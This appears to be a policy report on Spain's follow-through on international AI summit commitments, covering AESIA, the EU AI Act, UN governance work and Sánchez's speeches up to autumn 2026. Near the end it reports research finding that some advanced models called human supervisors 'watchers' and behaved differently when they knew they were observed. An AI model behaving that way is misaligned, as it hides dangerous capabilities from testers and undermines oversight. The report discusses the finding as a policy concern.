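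### Did Paris neglect safety?

The Paris summit disappointed many of the organisations that had welcomed Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, considered the statement vague and unambitious and urged countries not to sign it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS, which reported both reactions, pointed out that frontier AI had become far more capable since Bletchley and that the need for safeguards had therefore grown.

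The Paris Statement has a paragraph on safety, but it adds almost nothing to the earlier agreements. CSIS overstated the change when it wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. People discussed loss of control and other frontier risks at side events, where Yoshua Bengio presented the findings of the International AI Safety Report, which he had published a week before the summit.

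The organisers had a different view of what the public needed. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, called some fears about AI "exaggerated" and said it was time to move from science fiction to practical applications, according to El Diario de Atacama's *Cumbre de IA en Francia* (2025). The official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* makes a similar case. The organisers had consulted 800 companies and civil society groups, and respondents said they wanted a say in how companies designed AI and governments regulated it.

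This is a good reason to broaden the agenda, but not to drop the work on thresholds. Current applications can be useful even if future models could pose severe risks.

The criticism partly applies to Spain. Spain signed the text the Future of Life Institute had urged governments to reject, and neither Sánchez nor López is known to have asked for more on severe risks. But Spain did not organise the summit, and its signature is weak evidence of its own priorities because every EU government signed. Sánchez shared Bouverot's enthusiasm for practical uses of AI, but there is no sign that he thought the fears about frontier AI were exaggerated.

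## What has Spain done about its commitments since?

Spain has acted on much of what it agreed to at the summits, but mostly through work that it, the EU or the UN would probably have done anyway. It has nominated an expert to the International AI Safety Report, prepared to enforce the EU AI Act and helped create the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. It is not known to have tested a frontier model or proposed a risk threshold.

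### Shared science

The International AI Safety Report is the commitment most clearly linked to the summits, because it would not exist without Bletchley. The UK government launched it with a chair's statement, *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), which announced that Yoshua Bengio would chair the review, advised by a panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and other partners. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

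Spain's nominee to the panel was Nuria Oliver, director of the AI research institute ELLIS Alicante, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of 4 July 2025. The first edition had come out that January and planning for the second was just ending, so Oliver was probably the nominee for both. Some governments nominated officials instead, including France's national coordinator for AI and a UK chief scientific adviser. Because Spain chose a researcher, its seat on the panel indicates little about the government's own views on frontier AI.

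The job is also small. Panel members comment on a consolidated draft and promote the findings in their own countries. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the writers had full discretion over the content. Bengio and colleagues count Spain among 29 countries that nominated someone. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is not on the second edition's list, so Spain has stayed in a project the US appears to have left.

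Sánchez has made little public use of the report. The organisers planned to showcase it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but he did not mention it in his speech there, or in a longer speech on AI in Madrid that April. Both times he praised the UN's new scientific panel instead. Bengio and his colleagues had limited the report's second edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly so that it would complement the panel's broader work.

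### Testing and AESIA

In Seoul, Spain accepted a modest role in evaluations, though it never promised to test frontier models itself. AESIA is the obvious body to carry out that role.

Parliament authorised AESIA's creation in the budget law of December 2021, and the government approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023, ten weeks before Bletchley, as the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023) records. The agency would therefore almost certainly exist today without the summits.

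AESIA's statute allows for technical work. One of the agency's two subdirectorates covers reports and test infrastructure, and the other covers certification, the evaluation of trends, coordination and training, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado. In a presentation in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, AESIA (2024) said it next planned to recruit enough specialists to reach a critical mass, create a sandbox (a controlled setting where companies try out new rules) and evaluate the public ALIA language models to develop good practice. It also said that it should play a relevant part in the international debate.

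Evaluating ALIA would give a Spanish public body experience of testing a language model. But the government built ALIA to work well in Spanish and the co-official languages, not to compete with the most capable models, so the body would learn little about the severe risks that ministers described in Seoul.

Most of AESIA's documented work concerns a different kind of AI, the systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recruitment. In December 2025 Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, announced guides to help companies comply with the rules on these systems. The guides resulted from the sandbox, according to his ministry. In January 2026 MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026) described the agency's task as implementing EU rules and ensuring that AI is used responsibly and safely.

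AESIA is not known to have evaluated a frontier model by late 2026. The government's August review, *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), counts the creation of AESIA among the main milestones. Frontier models are not one of its six subjects, which are rights, training, the public sector, companies, industry and infrastructure.

The main reason is probably the division of work within the EU. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. From 2 August 2026, it was to check that providers identified and reduced systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. TeleSemana's *La Unión Europea estrena plan para blindar la ciberseguridad* (2026) reported this as part of a wider Commission plan on AI and cybersecurity. A Spanish agency with its own programme of frontier tests would partly duplicate the AI Office's work.

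Spain had no frontier testing programme, and the EU also lacked testing capacity. According to TeleSemana, the Commission recognised that most organisations that evaluate the security of AI were outside the EU. It planned to fund a European group of independent evaluators who could examine models before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre were due to build a secure platform by the end of 2026 for testing what models could do in realistic cyberattacks.

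The EU is also Spain's only known link to the international network of AI safety institutes that leaders proposed in Seoul, because the AI Office acts as the EU's institute. Spain has no public body with the title or main task of an AI safety institute.

There is even less evidence that Spain has acted on its Seoul commitment on risk thresholds, and no Spanish proposal is known. Companies have visibly done more. Bengio and his colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most of these plans are voluntary.

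### Risk-based policy

At Bletchley, Spain agreed to develop policies that match the level of risk. It can cite the EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, but the Act is weak evidence of the summit's influence. The Commission had proposed it in 2021, and Spain was already leading the member states' side of the negotiations when the summit opened.

The Act bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring, exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring emotions at work or in schools. Spain must enforce these bans regardless of what it said at Bletchley. The government's draft law of March 2025 divided enforcement between several authorities, with the data protection agency responsible for biometric systems and border management (ESMARTCITY, 2025).

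The cabinet approved a later version of the bill in the last week of May 2026 and presented it in La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026). López called it a law two days later, but it still needed parliament's approval. The Act itself applies directly in Spain, so the delay did not suspend it.

The sandbox also came from domestic and European policy. The Ministry for Digital Transformation presented it as part of the national AI strategy and the España Digital 2026 plan, not as part of any summit commitment. The government ended the sandbox in June 2026 and described it as the third great milestone of Spanish leadership on AI, after the negotiations on the Act and the creation of AESIA.

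### Sánchez in New Delhi

Sánchez's speech to the AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026 was the closest a Spanish leader had come to the language of Bletchley and Seoul. According to the official transcript, *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el plenario* (2026), he warned that power could become extremely concentrated, that malicious actors could misuse AI and that humans could lose control of it, and he called these risks "real and growing". He also warned of environmental harm and possible massive job losses, and said that current safeguards fell short.

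Misuse and loss of control are broadly the two severe risks in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The official summary of Sánchez's HispanIA 2040 speech, given a year before his New Delhi speech, mentions neither. His concerns may have grown, but such summaries can leave out important points. La Moncloa's news story about the New Delhi speech covers the concentration of power, jobs and the environment, but omits misuse and loss of control.

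Sánchez wanted governments to act through their national frameworks, and he gave Spain's 2021 Charter of Digital Rights and AESIA as examples. He said they also needed "an inclusive global governance framework", preferably through the UN, and González (2026) put this proposal in the headline, *Sánchez calls in New Delhi for "an inclusive global framework"*. Sánchez did not ask for tests of frontier models, risk thresholds or more work by the network of safety institutes.

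La Moncloa's account of his visit does not mention the summit's final text, and it remains unclear whether Spain endorsed it.

### The work at the United Nations

Spain has done most at the UN, and Sánchez's preference for working there was not new. The UN process began outside the summits. In 2024 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, presented a report on AI governance, and the UN's 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a general agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly later created an independent scientific panel to assess the evidence and a global dialogue where governments discuss what to do.

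Spain played a substantial part in negotiating both. Héctor Gómez, who attended the Paris summit, led the talks with his Costa Rican colleague, and countries adopted the resulting resolution by consensus. At a G20 meeting in Cape Town in September 2025, the secretary of state, María González Veracruz, presented this as a Spanish achievement to ministers and secretaries of state from 35 countries, according to the ministry's *Spain defends at G20 South Africa the strengthening of multilateralism* (2025).

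The government also made a voluntary contribution of three million euros in 2025, though official accounts differ slightly on its purpose. In May 2025 Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation said the money was for opening a division of the UN's digital technology office in Valencia. A year later it described the contribution more broadly, as support for Spain's initiatives on AI governance at the UN, including the panel and the dialogue.

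Sánchez announced the Valencia centre at the General Assembly in September 2025 and offered to host the panel's first meeting. At an event on the global dialogue in New York on 25 September, he called the occasion momentous, according to the transcript, *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el evento Diálogo Global* (2025).

The panel held its first in-person meeting in the Congress of Deputies in Madrid on 22 April 2026. Sánchez's opening speech was mostly about power. He said that five companies had almost 60% of the world market in generative AI, and that all five came from the country with 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the EU had 5%. Private companies in the United States had invested $286 billion in AI in 2025, which he compared to 17% of Spain's GDP. He asked how much of that investment had gone to safety and said he was convinced the figure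 was tiny. The full text is in *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración de la primera reunión* (2026).

He did not think regulation would be enough. He said it would be very hard to steer AI towards the ends society wanted unless companies agreed and scientists took part. He also argued that governments and scientists had limited the use of nuclear energy, and that public authorities now had to do something similar for the digital world.

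Sánchez ended by citing research in which OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research found that some advanced models called their human supervisors "watchers" in their reasoning and behaved differently when they were aware of being observed. He promised that governments would not be mere watchers while AI decided for itself when to follow the rules.

The finding matters most for testing, because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers may miss a dangerous capability. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report also describes this problem. Sánchez instead used the finding to argue for international cooperation in general. He clearly knew about one of the hardest problems in frontier safety, but he did not suggest that Spain or the UN should help solve it.

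**The laboratory in Valencia.** The centre opened on 28 May 2026 as the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, in a UN building in Quart de Poblet, just outside Valencia. Its director, Ana García Robles, is Spanish. Its staff are to compare how countries govern AI, help national rules work together and write reports for the UN's scientific panels and the General Assembly, according to the ministry's *Óscar López anima a "actuar ahora"* (2026). About 60 senior participants attended a first round of workshops over two days.

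Despite its name, the laboratory works on policy. Its remit includes risk assessment, but the ministry mentions no plan to test models. It is therefore not a substitute for an AI safety institute, though it fits the Bletchley promise to cooperate even where national approaches differ.

The first UN dialogue on AI governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. (It is separate from the AI summit due there in 2027.) Spain used it to launch an international coalition on children's rights and protection in the age of AI, with support from France, Kenya and the EU. Sixteen other countries joined, including Brazil, Canada, Japan and South Korea, as did the European Commission and UN bodies such as UNICEF.

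The coalition's members promised to develop AI that is safe and respects children's rights, to share good practice and to give children a real say in the systems that affect them. They were concerned about manipulation, harmful content, AI-generated sexual abuse images and algorithms that target minors. The ministry's announcement, *España lanza con una veintena de países y organizaciones la Coalición Internacional* (2026), contains no deadline or means of enforcement, so the coalition has the same weakness as the summit declarations.

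The coalition came more from Spain's dispute with social media companies than from the summits. López said in Geneva that governments should not repeat with AI the mistakes they had made with social networks, and he described Spanish plans to keep under-16s off those networks and hold the platforms' executives to account. Spain would probably have launched something similar, and done much of its UN work, without the Bletchley summit. However, the Paris Statement committed Spain to supporting the UN panel and dialogue, and it has done so.

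### Autumn 2026

Sánchez spoke about AI with more urgency in a speech in Madrid on 21 September 2026. He said that deregulated, opaque AI, launched at full speed and in very few hands, was the perfect recipe for a catastrophe. He said that self-regulation did not work and that governments had to coordinate because the technology did not respect borders. Agence France-Presse reported the speech in Noovo Info's *Le premier ministre espagnol met en garde contre l'effet «dévastateur»* (2026).

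Sánchez presented Plan IA360, a 12-month programme. It includes more supervision of AI, aid for small companies and changes in education, according to Euronews' *Sánchez pide poner límites a la IA y señala a los "tecno-oligarcas"* (2026). The government would also bring employers and unions together to agree a "new social contract" for AI, but Sánchez gave no details. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360 y promueve un acuerdo de país* (2026) gave equal weight to the economic opportunities the plan was meant to secure.

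Sánchez took the same message to New York. Before the trip, *Sánchez se vuelca en EEUU contra los tecno-oligarcas* (Muñoz, 2026) presented AI regulation as one of its main themes. On 22 September he called for a global alliance for responsible AI to counter the "tech oligarchs", according to *Sánchez reclama una alianza global para una IA responsable* (Mosos Franco, 2026). He also disputed President Donald Trump's positions on AI, Iran and climate change, according to *Sánchez desmonta el discurso de Trump ante la ONU* (El Plural, 2026).

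By then Anthropic and OpenAI had called for their own models to be developed more slowly. Sánchez's complaint about AI "at full speed" suggests some sympathy with the idea, but he is not known to have supported a slowdown. In his April speech he had said that the EU's rules were not meant to hold back innovation, which he thought could not be done. Neither he nor any of his ministers is known to have explained what Spain wants from the 2027 summit in Geneva.

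Some critics on the left thought he had already moved too close to the companies. El Salto's *El cártel del miedo y cómo Pedro Sánchez compró el pánico* (2026) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had made a business out of a danger they were creating, and pointed out that when they called for a slower pace, they also asked for an exemption from antitrust law. It accused Sánchez of adopting the industry's category of "frontier model" and of handing ownership of computing power to two large Spanish companies, Telefónica and ACS.

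The first accusation is weak. Spain had accepted the idea of frontier AI three years earlier, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other governments, and the risks can be real even if companies have a commercial interest in them. The point about ownership is stronger. In New Delhi, Sánchez said that AI should not be in the hands of a few, and in the same speech he cited a Telefónica-led project for a "gigafactory", a very large AI computing centre, as evidence of Spain's ambition. Spanish ownership could make the country less dependent on American companies, but it might not spread control of AI more widely.
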